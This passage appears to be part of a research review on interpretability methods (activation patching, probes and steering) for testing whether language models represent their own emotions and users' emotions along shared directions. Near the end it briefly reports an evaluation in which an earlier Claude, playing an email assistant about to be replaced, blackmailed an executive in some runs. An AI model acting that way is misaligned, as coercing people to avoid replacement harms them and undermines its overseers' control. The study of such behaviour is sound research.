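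1. In the source run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the target run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token the researcher replaces its activation with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

If the prediction moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it doesn't, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers usually repeat the third step for many layers and tokens.

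To measure how far the prediction moves, they compare logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The logit difference for fear could be the logit of "afraid" minus the logit of "calm". It equals the natural logarithm of how many times more probable "afraid" is. The recovered effect is

recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the source run, −1.0 in the target run and 2.0 after patching. The patch has moved it 3.0 of the 4.0 between the two runs, so the recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means the difference now matches the source run. As in the persona experiment, the effect would look more complete in probabilities, with a recovery of about 0.90 if "afraid" and "calm" are the only options.

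The best token to patch depends on the layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched sentences in which either a linguist or an actor sees a student. Patches worked at the noun that differed in early layers and at the final token in late layers, after the model had moved the information there. For emotion, an early patch should therefore target the words that describe the situation, and a later one the token just before the answer. A patch could also target any later mention of the person, where Claude's activations showed that person's emotion again.

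### Crossing emotion with bearer

For a self–other test, the prompts should differ only in the emotion and who feels it. For example, every prompt can describe the same sailor, whose boat is either taking on water or moored in a harbour. The sailor is either the character the Assistant is playing or the user. No prompt names an emotion.

| | Boat taking on water | Boat moored in a harbour |
|---|---|---|
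| The Assistant plays the sailor; "How do you feel?" | Assistant afraid | Assistant calm |
| The user is the sailor; "How does the user feel?" | User afraid | User calm |

To test transfer from other to self, the researcher copies an activation from the prompt with the frightened user into the one with the calm Assistant. The reverse patch copies an activation from the prompt with the frightened Assistant into the one with the calm user. Because the two questions differ in length, the researcher must patch between tokens with the same role, such as the last token before the answer.

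The result means little without patches from other sources. Here are invented results for the calm Assistant, with a logit difference of −1.0 before patching and 3.0 when the Assistant is afraid:

| Source of the patch | Logit difference after patching | Recovery | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant afraid | 2.0 | 0.75 | How much any patch at this layer and token can do |
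| User afraid | 1.4 | 0.60 | Transfer from other to self |
| User angry | 0.2 | 0.30 | How much comes from any unpleasant emotion |
| User in a neutral situation | −0.8 | 0.05 | How much comes from disturbing the model |

The patch from the frightened user is 80% as effective as the one from the frightened Assistant (0.60/0.75). But a patch from an angry user produces half of the frightened user's effect, so that half isn't specific to fear. This can happen with real texts too. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) interprets patches between texts with and without emotion words as carrying a general signal that something emotional is happening.

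All four recoveries use the frightened Assistant's 3.0 as the source value, even when the patch came from the user. The logit difference in the frightened user's own prompt measures how strongly the model favors calling the user afraid. If that value were 5.0, using it would lower the recovery from 0.60 to 0.40, even though the patch had the same effect.

### Why copying the whole activation proves little

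Patching the whole activation from a user prompt into a self prompt can succeed even if the model has entirely separate fear directions for itself and for the user. As the first section noted, the patch copies the bearer term g(b) and the binding term m along with the emotion. It also copies the topic and the question. The copied activation therefore contains the user's fear, a marker for the user and the information that the question is about the user. The later layers turned that combination into "afraid" in the source run, and they may well do so again after the patch.

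Patching the last layer's activation at the final token always transfers the source prompt's answer, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that activation. The same problem begins at whichever earlier layer first encodes the output word. Lettered answer options help if their order differs between the source and target prompts, because a copied letter then stands for a different emotion in the target prompt.

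Using a different emotion for every role can show whether the patch carried the emotion itself or whose emotion to report. For example, the target prompt could contain a frightened user and a calm Assistant and ask "How do you feel?", while the source prompt contains a sad user and asks "How does the user feel?" If the patched model answers "sad", the patch carried the source's emotion. If it answers "afraid", the patch redirected the question to the user, and the model looked up that user's emotion in the target text. With only one frightened user in the source and a calm Assistant in the target, both of these would produce the same answer.

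### Swapping only one component

A narrower patch changes the activation only along an emotion direction v, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + (v·h_source)v

The second term removes the target's component along v, and the third adds the source's. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a target activation h = (2, 1, 5) and a source activation (7, 3.5, −3). Their components along v are 2 and 7, so the patch adds 5v and gives h′ = (5, 5, 5). The third coordinate, which could encode who has the emotion, stays at 5, while copying the whole activation would have changed it to −3.

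The formula is equivalent to steering along v with strength v·h_source − v·h. Its advantage over ordinary steering is that it sets the component along v to a value the model reached on a real text. Patches along random directions are still necessary, for the same reasons as in cross-steering.

In the patch from the frightened user to the calm Assistant, v should first be the attribution direction, because the user's fear is represented along it. If the cosine between this direction and the self-expression direction is c, moving the activation by d along one moves it by only c·d along the other. If the two directions are orthogonal, the patch should therefore have no effect on an answer that depends only on the self-expression direction.

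Using the self-expression direction as v instead tests whether the user's fear is detectable along the Assistant's direction. The pain results suggest how large this effect might be. In Ferrara's three models, third-person pain sentences projected about half as far on the first-person direction as first-person ones. A patch along this direction from a third-person pain sentence would therefore move a neutral first-person text about half as far as a patch from a first-person one. If the answer changed in proportion, the recovery would also be about half as large.

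| Patch | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation, same perspective | The layer and token carry the answer | The researcher has picked the wrong place, or the model doesn't report this emotion; no other patch here is informative |
| Whole activation, other perspective | Expected under all three hypotheses | The source's answer does not survive in the new context, perhaps because later layers reread the target text |
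| One direction, same perspective | The direction can change this answer | A probe can read the direction, but it does not drive this answer |
| One direction, other perspective | The component along that direction has the same effect for both bearers | If the other patches worked, this emotion depends on different directions for self and other |

Patching only the component along v can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. One check is to do the opposite patch, copying everything except the component along v. If that works as well, other directions also carry the emotion. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a study of how models recognize text they did not write, similarly split a patch into the part inside a chosen subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions) and the part at right angles to it. Xing and colleagues applied a similar split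 to steering. They divided each emotion direction of a vision-language model into a part in a subspace shared across models and sources and a remainder, and the shared part kept its effect on the intended emotion.

### Patching the emotion that a model attributes

Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no study that patches an emotion directly between self and other prompts. The closest studies locate the components for attribution and for self-expression separately.

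*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) tested attribution by patching ten models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. Crowd workers had written the texts, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife", to describe an event that made them feel a particular emotion. The model chose one of 13 emotion labels as its next word. It matched the writer's label at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers, and the researchers kept only the texts that the model had labeled correctly.

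The experiment copied activations at the last token from one text to another with a different label, across five neighbouring layers at once. A patch counted as successful only if the model switched to exactly the source text's label. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, copying the residual stream had no effect in the early layers and usually transferred the label from about layer 10 on. That result alone is weak evidence, because late activations already contain the answer.

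The researchers therefore also patched the two updates that each layer adds to the residual stream, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Patching the attention update worked mainly in layers 9 to 11, and patching the feed-forward update worked slightly later. At around layer 9, the last token also began to attend to emotionally important words. This suggests that attention collects the emotional information there and the feed-forward networks then process it. When the task was to name the first word of the text instead, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers don't matter most for every task this model performs.

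Tak and colleagues published success rates only as heatmaps, but Keeman used the same prompt format with eight emotions and reported the rates as numbers. On texts containing emotion words, patching at the best layer transferred the label in 75% of cases in Llama 3.2 1B and 87.5% in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 12.5% by chance. The best layer in Llama 3.2 1B was layer 11, which agrees with the earlier result.

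Nearly all of these texts are hard to classify as self or other, because they use "I" or "my" grammatically for the self while the model is attributing the emotion to a stranger. The layers identified in the two studies might work differently when the emotion belongs to "she" or to the user of a chat, and neither study patched between such texts.

### Locating the components that express emotion

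In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the components behind self-expression. They criticize earlier work, including that of Tak and colleagues, for studying how models recognize emotions rather than how they express them. They ran their main experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and repeated them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The user describes an everyday event with a good, neutral or bad outcome, and an instruction tells the model to reply in one of six emotions, for example "Always reply in anger". Every emotion is paired with every outcome, so the model may have to reply angrily to good news. This is useful for a self–other test because the expressed emotion doesn't depend on the user's situation. The researchers computed a direction for each emotion at the last token before the reply, after subtracting the average over all six emotions for the same event.

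However, the instruction names the emotion, and the directions already separated the emotions perfectly at layer 0, where the model has done little more than attend to that word. Still, the directions do more than detect the word. When the researchers removed the instruction and added the directions at layers 11 to 20, another model judged that 91% of the replies expressed the intended emotion.

Wang and colleagues located the components without patching between runs. They calculated how much each feed-forward neuron adds along the emotion direction. For attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer), they set one head at a time to zero and measured how much the projection on that direction fell. They checked both rankings by zeroing the top-ranked neurons or heads. In Llama, the top two to four neurons in each layer accounted for most of the drop that neurons could cause.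 They then combined the most important heads and neurons into a "circuit" for each emotion. Adding the typical activity for an emotion to its circuit produced that emotion in 99.65% of replies, with no instruction.

The results for Qwen are much less clear. Ordinary steering produced happiness and surprise in 93% of replies, but anger, sadness and disgust in under 5% and fear in none. Using the circuits at double strength raised the average across all six emotions to 66%, but anger reached only 18% and fear 41%. The evidence for specific heads is also weak. Setting one random head per layer to zero lowered the emotion score by 129, which is more than the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. The evidence for specific neurons is stronger, with the score falling by 0.3 for two random neurons per layer and by 71 to 200 for the top two.

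### Whether the two sets of components can be compared

The two studies have no model in common, and they measured different things. One recorded which label the model chose, and the other ranked components by their effect on an internal direction. Layer 10 of a 16-layer model and layer 12 of a 28-layer model are both somewhere in the middle, but they can't be matched more precisely than that.

Bollepally and colleagues studied the same model as Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which provides a partial link. Their probes identified the user's emotion best at layer 11 (63.6% accuracy). Clusters for the emotion the model was about to express appeared from layer 9 and were clear by layer 12. Information about the user's emotion and about the model's own tone is thus available at about the same depth, but the two could use entirely different neurons among the thousands in a layer.

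A direct comparison would rank the heads and neurons of one model for both tasks and count how many appear on both lists. The Llama circuits provide a baseline: the overlap between two expressed emotions averaged 0.45 for heads and 0.06 for neurons, so the heads seem to contribute to several emotions and the neurons mostly to one. If attributed fear and expressed fear shared 45% of their heads, they would therefore be no more alike than two different expressed emotions are on average. Sharing 30% of their neurons would be stronger evidence of a common circuit, because that is five times the average for neurons.

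Researchers could patch each head in both tasks so that both rankings use the same measure. Attribution patching approximates this with less compute by multiplying the difference between the source and target activations by the gradient of the answer, which is how fast the answer changes with that activation. (The name does not refer to attributing emotions.) *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) used it to score every head in a 32-layer model on tasks that called for empathic replies. Scoring the heads the same way on "How does the user feel?" would give a second ranking on the same scale.

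### When the answer about the self is blocked

A patch into "How do you feel?" may fail for reasons unrelated to whether the directions are shared. In two of his models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Ferrara added the pain direction at the token from which the model reports its state, after each of seven layers in turn. Even at the best layer and strength, Llama named pain in only 5 of 60 trials and Qwen in only 1 of 60. This intervention is close to the narrow patch described above, and a change of perspective could not have caused its failure because the direction was built from first-person sentences.

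When the models had to choose between two states and could not answer "nothing", adding a direction at an early layer moved their choices towards sadness, joy or a topic such as the ocean, but not towards pain. A general reluctance to report a change therefore does not fully explain why these models don't name pain.

Qwen2.5-7B also resisted expressing negative emotions in the circuit study, which Wang and colleagues attribute to safety training. It would therefore be a poor choice for patching fear, and joy might be a better emotion to start with. Patching in both directions also helps. If even the frightened Assistant's activation cannot make the calm Assistant say "afraid", the patch from the user can't be interpreted, but the reverse patch into "How does the user feel?" may still work.

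### What patching has shown about beliefs

Research on beliefs has gone further in separating a state from the person who holds it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories such as one about a barista whose coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk without her noticing. Probes on some attention heads predicted with over 80% accuracy whether a statement was true according to the barista, and probes on others predicted whether it was true in the story. "Self" in the title refers to this second, all-knowing view. Steering towards "true for her, false in fact" raised the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Bortoletto and colleagues then extended the work to more model families and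 sizes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) swapped activations between runs instead of steering.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports the closest precedent for a self–other emotion patch. In its experiment, a text states that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red, and the model completes a sentence about either Anna's belief or the fact. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace so that swapping the activation within it changed the color in the answer about Anna. In three models, the subspace trained on belief also changed the answer about reality, and one trained on reality changed the answer about Anna, at 87% to 95% of full effect. Belief and reality seem to share one "slot" for the color.

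A separate subspace at the end of the question selects which color the model reports. The researchers copied its values from a text about a different object in a third color. The model switched from the real color to Anna's believed color every time and never gave the third color, so the patch changed which fact the model looked up without carrying over a color. Removing this subspace from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on beliefs from 96% to 0%, while removing a random one had almost no effect. The subspace therefore probably matters when the model runs without patching, too.

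A probe at the color word still classified with perfect accuracy whether the word belonged to the belief or to the fact. A probe can therefore fully decode the bearer at a token where the component that controls the answer does not use that information.

If emotions work in the same way, swapping the slot would make the model describe either the user or the Assistant as afraid, depending on whom the question is about, and swapping the selector would make a calm Assistant report the user's fear as its own. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a philosophical assessment of whether models have states that feel good or bad, argues that even if the same emotion directions serve self and other, some mechanism outside them could mark an emotion as the model's own. A selector would be a natural candidate. But the distinction between self and other may not work like the one between belief and reality, and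 a model could use separate slots for emotions even if it uses a shared slot for colors.

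## Ruling out shared words, grammar and topic

A probe fit on "I am terrified" may also detect "she is terrified" only because both sentences contain the word "terrified". Conversely, a change of pronoun or format can make one emotion direction look like two.

### Perfect transfer from a single word

A bag-of-words representation records how often each word occurs in a text and nothing else. With the vocabulary I, am, she, is, terrified, calm, "I am terrified" becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and "I am calm" becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Their difference is a "self" direction for terror:

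v(self) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1)

The same subtraction for "she is terrified" and "she is calm" gives an identical vector, so the self and other directions have a cosine of 1. The table lists the dot product of v(self) with several new sentences, ignoring words outside the vocabulary.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| She is terrified | 1 |
| She is calm | −1 |
| She is not terrified | 1 |
| She counts the exits again | 0 |
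| I am terrified, she is calm | 0 |
| I am calm, she is terrified | 0 |

The counts contain no information about a feeling or who has it. The probe still transfers perfectly to the first two sentences, with an AUC of 1 and projections as large as in the first person, as the hypothesis of one shared direction predicts. The last two sentences have identical counts, so no probe using only the counts could identify who is terrified.

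A language model's activations contain far more than word counts, but a linear probe will use whatever separates its training texts.

### One direction that looks like two

Suppose a model has a single fear direction, and its activations have three coordinates, for fear, first-person grammar and third-person grammar. "I am terrified" is at (2, 3, 0) and "She is terrified" is at (2, 0, 3). If the controls are impersonal sentences such as "The bus leaves at nine", at (0, 0, 0), the difference-of-means directions for self-expression and attribution are (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3). Their cosine is 4/13, or about 0.31, even though the model represents fear identically in both cases.

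Classification fails too. The self probe scores "I am terrified" at 13 and the controls at 0, so a researcher might set the threshold halfway, at 6.5. "She is terrified" scores only 4, so the probe classifies it as not afraid. If the controls use the same grammatical person as the terrified sentences, such as "I am at the bus stop" at (0, 3, 0), both directions become (2, 0, 0) and their cosine is 1.

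Chat tags can confound the comparison, as pronouns can, if the texts about the self follow an "Assistant" tag and the texts about others are plain stories. A fixed ending can also confound it. The pain sentences described earlier end with "I feel:", which works when the narrator's own finger is bleeding. When the finger is someone else's, the natural continuation is the narrator's reaction, perhaps horror or pity, rather than the other person's pain. Changing the ending to "She feels:" avoids this problem but changes the pronoun right where the researcher reads the activation.

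Matched controls remove only the effects of format that are the same for every text. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, computed emotion directions from pairs of texts that shared an instruction, so the instruction's effect should have cancelled out. Yet changing the instruction or adding a speaker label still changed how well the directions worked in the early layers. The instruction also affects probe accuracy. On Twitter posts, a six-way emotion probe at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was right 54% of the time when the model had only read the post, and 79% when the prompt had asked for the emotion. A study that takes its "self" activations from free replies and its "other" activations from a labeling task could find a gap this large between them even if whose emotion it was had no effect.

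The choice of dataset mattered less in the later layers. The researchers took directions from texts written by a language model and tested them on crowd workers' descriptions, dialogues and tweets. A direction was right when a text with the emotion projected further along it than a text with another emotion, so chance is 50%. For fear in Llama-3.1-8B, the direction from the model-written texts was right 95% of the time on the crowd workers' descriptions, compared with 92% for a direction taken from those descriptions. The corresponding figures were 96% and 98% on dialogues, and 78% and 73% on tweets. All these figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best layer. In Gemma-2-9B's early layers, directions for the same emotion from different datasets had low cosines and sometimes pointed in opposite directions, but they became similar from the middle layers on. A low self–other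 cosine in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the direction depends on who has the emotion.

A large component unrelated to emotion can also hide a similarity between two directions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, examined two small Qwen2.5 models. In the smaller one, a single component accounted for 99.7% of the variation in neutral text at the layer they used. They compared a direction for positive versus negative emotions with one for positive versus negative tweets. Removing that component from the emotion directions raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.72.

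### A test without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman tests whether emotion probes still work on texts without emotion words. The keyword-rich set has 80 texts by crowd workers, ten for each of eight emotions, with phrases such as "I was devastated". The keyword-free set has 96 vignettes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. One grief vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee and a small urn. Each emotion has twelve vignettes, four on each of three topics, and each vignette has a neutral counterpart on the same topic.

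Keeman tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. He placed two worked examples that did contain emotion words before every text, and read the activation at the colon after "Answer". Leaving out the examples made almost no difference in the one model he checked.

Probes trained to distinguish emotional from neutral vignettes reached an AUC of 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models by the sixth layer. Identifying the emotion was harder without emotion words. The table gives the AUC for telling the eight emotions apart at the best layer. Chance is 0.5 for AUC, and the 12.5% chance level in the paper applies to accuracy.

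| Model | Keyword-rich | Keyword-free | Trained on keyword-rich, tested on keyword-free | Trained on keyword-free, tested on keyword-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
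| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

A probe that detected only keywords such as "devastated" would score at chance on the vignettes, and these probes score far above chance. Transfer was worse from keyword-rich to keyword-free texts than in the other direction, as expected if probes trained on keyword-rich texts relied partly on words that the vignettes lack. The probes also transfer across grammatical person, since the crowd workers mostly described their own experiences and the vignettes describe someone else's. However, Keeman did not design the experiment to test this, and the texts also differ in author, length and style.

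Wording alone can also cause a large gap in results. In Llama 1B instruct, replacing the vignettes' own probe with the keyword-rich one lowers AUC by 0.12. When Keeman disabled one attention layer at a time in that model, accuracy on keyword-free texts fell by more than 20% for 12 of the 16 layers, but accuracy on keyword-rich texts fell that much for only one. These differences were much smaller in the larger models. If the Assistant names its fear and the user only describes a situation, a researcher could mistake differences like these for a difference between self and other.

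Removing emotion words still leaves words that hint at an emotion, however, such as "urn", which suggests grief. Keeman checked the vignettes against fixed lists of emotion and sentiment words and found few matches. A classifier trained on the vignettes' own vocabulary would be a much harder test. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting vivid writing, he also ran it on 24 detailed but unemotional passages about topics like watchmaking and tidal flats. At layer 10 of Llama 1B instruct, the probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional. At layer 0 the average was 0.32, and some passages scored above 0.5. Keeman calls the layer 0 probe "effectively a bag-of-words classifier".

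Topic is a bigger problem for telling the emotions apart. Keeman used five-fold cross-validation, stratified by emotion, so each test fold contained at most three of an emotion's twelve vignettes. Each topic had four of the twelve, so the training data always included at least one vignette with the same emotion and topic as a test vignette. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise bereavement rather than grief. A separate test asked whether vignettes with the same emotion resembled each other across topics. None of its 48 comparisons was significant after correction, but with four vignettes per topic it had only about a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so it remains unclear whether the probe recognised emotions or topics.

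### What the patches between the two sets carried

Keeman also patched activations between texts. Within the keyword-free set, patching at the best layer succeeded in 45% to 63% of cases in the three models he tabulated, again well above chance. He then patched from keyword-rich texts into keyword-free ones. In each of the three models, 87.5% of these patches succeeded when both texts had the same emotion, and all succeeded when the emotions differed.

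He concludes that these patches carry a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then works out the specific emotion from the target text. If so, a patch from a frightened user to a calm Assistant could succeed without carrying any fear. But the conclusion depends on what counts as a success. Consider a patch from a text about rage into one about grief:

| Definition of success | What a 100% success rate would mean |
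|---|---|
| The answer moves towards "rage", the source's emotion | The patch carries a specific emotion |
| The answer is "grief", the target's emotion | The patch leaves the specific emotion to the target text |

Keeman's description of the method and his results caption both describe the measure as a shift towards the source emotion. On that definition, his result contradicts his conclusion and would be an ordinary transfer of the answer. Such a transfer is unsurprising as late as layer 26 of 32, where Llama 8B did best.

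His conclusion fits the other definition, and he writes that the patches improved accuracy whatever the source emotion. He may have scored them that way, in which case the result needs a baseline, because a patch that did nothing would count as a success whenever the model already answered "grief". The same-emotion patches can't settle the matter, because their source and target answers are identical.

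The difference between the two success rates is also too small to support a conclusion. The same-emotion rate comes from 8 pairs, of which 7 succeeded, and the different-emotion rate comes from 17 pairs. A single failure placed at random among the 25 pairs would fall in the same-emotion group 32% of the time. The pattern recurs across models, but they were all tested on the same texts and may have failed on the same pair. The claim that patches carry salience rather than a specific emotion is therefore unproven. Counting how often the patched model answers with the source's emotion, the target's or neither would test it directly.

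### Changing the meaning and keeping the words

Sofroniew and colleagues also kept emotion words out of the texts they used to find their emotion directions. They told Claude to write stories without the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. But Claude repeated stock phrases across first-person and third-person stories. In the published samples for "nervous", a first-person narrator keeps wiping sweaty palms on their jeans, and so does James in a third-person story. For "surprised", one narrator's "jaw went slack", and so did that of a woman called Jenny. A probe trained on first-person stories could therefore work on third-person ones by detecting these phrases rather than the emotion.

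A better control keeps the wording almost the same but changes the meaning. The researchers wrote a prompt in which a user says they feel great, have just taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol and want more. A second version changed only one digit, making the dose a life-threatening 8,000 mg. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" projection was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was largest at the colon before Claude's reply. A probe that only tracked words would not be expected to score "8" as more frightening than "1". The test does not identify whose terror the projection represents, since the user in the dangerous version is cheerful.

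Negation shows a similar pattern. At the emotion word, early layers had about the same positive projection whether the user reported feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the projection had fallen to near zero for the negated version. A few words later, at the end of the statement, even early layers distinguished the two versions. At the colon before the reply, only later layers did. A self–other test that reads an early layer at the emotion word would therefore mostly measure the word.

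In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) left the key words in their prompts. They asked Gemma-2-9B-it to pick a number from 1 to 3 and maximise its points, where some choices also brought "pain" or "pleasure" of a stated intensity. Probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly from layers 0 and 1. Success this early suggests that attention had simply copied the word to the last token. A classifier using only counts of words and word pairs also captured much of the signal.

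The probes also weren't tested on held-out data. The paper's prompt formats allow 36 wordings, and a linear classifier using the model's 3,584-dimensional activations can fit almost any labeling of 36 points perfectly. The steering results are more informative. Adding the pleasure-minus-pain direction changed the model's preference between 2 and 3, most strongly at the attention output of layer 14, the second-to-last layer examined. This shows that the direction can affect the choice, but it may still represent only the words "pleasure" and "pain".

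In his replication in Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the token with the highest projection onto an emotion direction was seldom the emotion word, and often not where the emotional content of the passage was. Over whole passages, however, all 171 directions separated their own emotion from ordinary text by at least one standard deviation. To tell which of two people is afraid, it is therefore safer to average the projection over the clause about each person than to rely on the highest-scoring token.

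### Valence in place of a specific emotion

As the pain results showed, a direction measured against neutral text also picks up general unpleasantness, which could make the directions for one's own fear and someone else's fear look more alike than they are. For example, if the coordinates are unpleasantness, one's own fear and someone else's fear, the self direction measured against neutral text might be (3, 1, 0) and the direction for others (3, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.9. If the controls are instead texts about anger, at (3, 0, 0), the directions become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine is 0. In this example, the model's representations of one's own fear and someone else's fear have only unpleasantness in common.

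Emotion directions overlap heavily with sentiment. Khan and colleagues measured how much of a separate direction for positive versus negative text lay in the space spanned by directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The share was 41% to 67%, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. A classifier using only a tweet's projections on the eight emotion directions distinguished positive tweets from negative ones with 89% to 91% accuracy.

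Removing the emotion directions also reduced the models' accuracy at classifying tweets, by 2.4 percentage points more than a random change of equal size in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. For movie reviews, the extra loss was at most 0.7 points and not significant after correction. Khan and colleagues conclude that none of this establishes a "uniquely emotional mechanism", because the effects may come from the sentiment that the directions share.

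Valence alone is enough to separate fear from calm or joy, so a self–other test should check whether the probe can distinguish fear from anger and sadness when the same individual has the emotion. Some directions may still be hard to tell apart. Hollowell found that directions for generic distress were weak and tended to peak on the same passages.

### Steering that promotes emotion words

Steering with a fear direction can directly make fear words more likely, no matter who the sentence is about. It would also do this in text that doesn't involve anyone's feelings.

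A prompt that doesn't describe anyone's emotion can serve as a baseline. Suppose that steering raises the log-odds of "afraid" by 2.0 after "I feel", by 1.9 after "She feels", and by 1.6 after "The next word on the list is". Subtracting the baseline leaves only 0.4 and 0.3 as possible effects on the emotion attributed to a particular person, so it would be wrong to treat 2.0 and 1.9 as evidence of nearly complete transfer.

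Word promotion can't explain some effects of steering. In the preference test described earlier, for example, Claude answered only with the letter A or B. In another test, an earlier version of Claude played a company's email assistant and discovered that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate substantially, and adding "calm" lowered it. Emotion directions thus affect decisions as well as vocabulary, at least for the character Claude is playing. In an equivalent test for attribution, the model would predict what a second character will do.

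### Stimuli for a self–other test

The controls can be combined in one set of texts. Each text puts one person in an emotional situation and another somewhere uneventful:

"I am in the cellar and you are at the beach, and neither of us has a phone."

The next sentence determines the emotion of the person in the cellar, without naming it:

| Emotion | Second sentence |
|---|---|
| Fear | The door has jammed and the water is up to the third step. |
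| Anger | The neighbour has broken the lock again and taken the wine. |
| Sadness | The old dog's basket is still there, a week after the vet's last visit. |
| Joy | The lost cat is asleep in a box with four kittens. |
| Neutral | The shelves hold paint, rope and a spare lamp. |

Swapping the two people gives "You are in the cellar and I am at the beach", which contains the same words. The person at the beach cannot know what is happening in the cellar, so there is little reason to think they share the emotion.

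Both versions of each text end with the same sentence, which mentions both people: "I have a red coat and you have a blue one." The researcher averages the projection on the fear direction over each person's half of this sentence, then compares that average when the person is in the cellar and when they are at the beach. Suppose the self direction gives the "I" half 2.4 in the cellar and 0.6 at the beach, and the "you" half 1.9 and 0.7. The differences are 1.8 and 1.2. A probe that only counted words would give a difference of 0 for both halves, because the two versions contain the same words. Half of the texts should put "you" first in the last sentence, in case the order matters.

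In a normal chat, "I" always refers to the current speaker. Quotation separates the two, and makes it possible to cross pronoun, character and speaker completely:

| Who writes the text | Bearer when "I" am in the cellar | Bearer when "you" are in the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| User | User, currently speaking | Assistant, not speaking |
| Assistant | Assistant, currently speaking | User, not speaking |
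| Assistant, quoting the user | User, not speaking | Assistant, currently speaking |
| User, quoting the Assistant | Assistant, not speaking | User, currently speaking |

With 20 topics like the cellar, five emotions and these eight combinations, the set has 800 texts. Every topic has to include every emotion, or the probe could use the topic to identify the emotion. The researcher fits the directions on 15 topics and tests them on the other five, then rotates until every topic has been tested. Otherwise, a probe fitted on the self versions of the cellar texts could transfer to the versions about others by recognising the sentence about rising water that they share.

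Several baselines should go through the same procedure:

- Averaged word embeddings, which may identify some emotions from words like "water" but cannot identify the bearer, since both versions have the same average.
- Counts of words and word pairs, which can partly detect the bearer, because "am in" and "are in" differ.
- The same language model reading each text with its words shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary and removes the grammar.

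The model's transfer on unseen topics should clearly exceed all three, even when the only choices are fear, anger and sadness. A few dozen pairs that differ only in one digit or a "not" would also help test whether transfer depends on meaning.

Human readers should also rate how both people in each text probably feel. Keeman wrote all his vignettes himself and had no independent panel check them, and a text that makes the person at the beach seem worried would make the comparison less clear. A model with at least 8 billion parameters is the better choice for a first attempt, because in Keeman's results the smallest models' performance dropped the most when the texts had no emotion words.

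## What each possible result would show

Suppose a team runs all three tests for fear in one model, using matched texts like those described above. The results will apply only to the contrast that the texts vary. In Claude, the fear direction should transfer between the Assistant's fear and the user's when each is measured on that speaker's own turn, but not between the current speaker's fear and the listener's.

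### All three tests positive

If all three tests match the predictions for one shared direction, they rule out separate directions for self-expression and attribution to others. Clearly smaller projections or effects when a direction from one perspective is tested on the other would suggest an additional component that depends on who has the emotion.

Successful transfer would not show that the model confuses itself with the user, since it can represent who has the emotion separately from the emotion direction. It also would not show that a user's fear normally carries over to the Assistant, because in steering and patching experiments the researcher introduces that fear.

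Finding transfer would also not make "I am afraid" evidence of an inner state. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for a state only if the "I" refers to the model and the state helps produce the statement. Often the "I" does not refer to the model. When Šekrst asked the instruction-trained OLMo 2 1B to write diary entries as itself, 24 of 25 described a human's day.

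Steering seems to address the other requirement by showing that an internal direction helps produce the answer. But Šekrst objects to an earlier steering experiment whose direction came from the difference between replies that affirm consciousness and replies that deny it. Steering with such a direction shows only that a reply depends on the model's disposition to give it. A fear direction taken from the Assistant's fearful replies has the same weakness. Taking the direction from the tokens that describe the frightening situation would reduce the problem.

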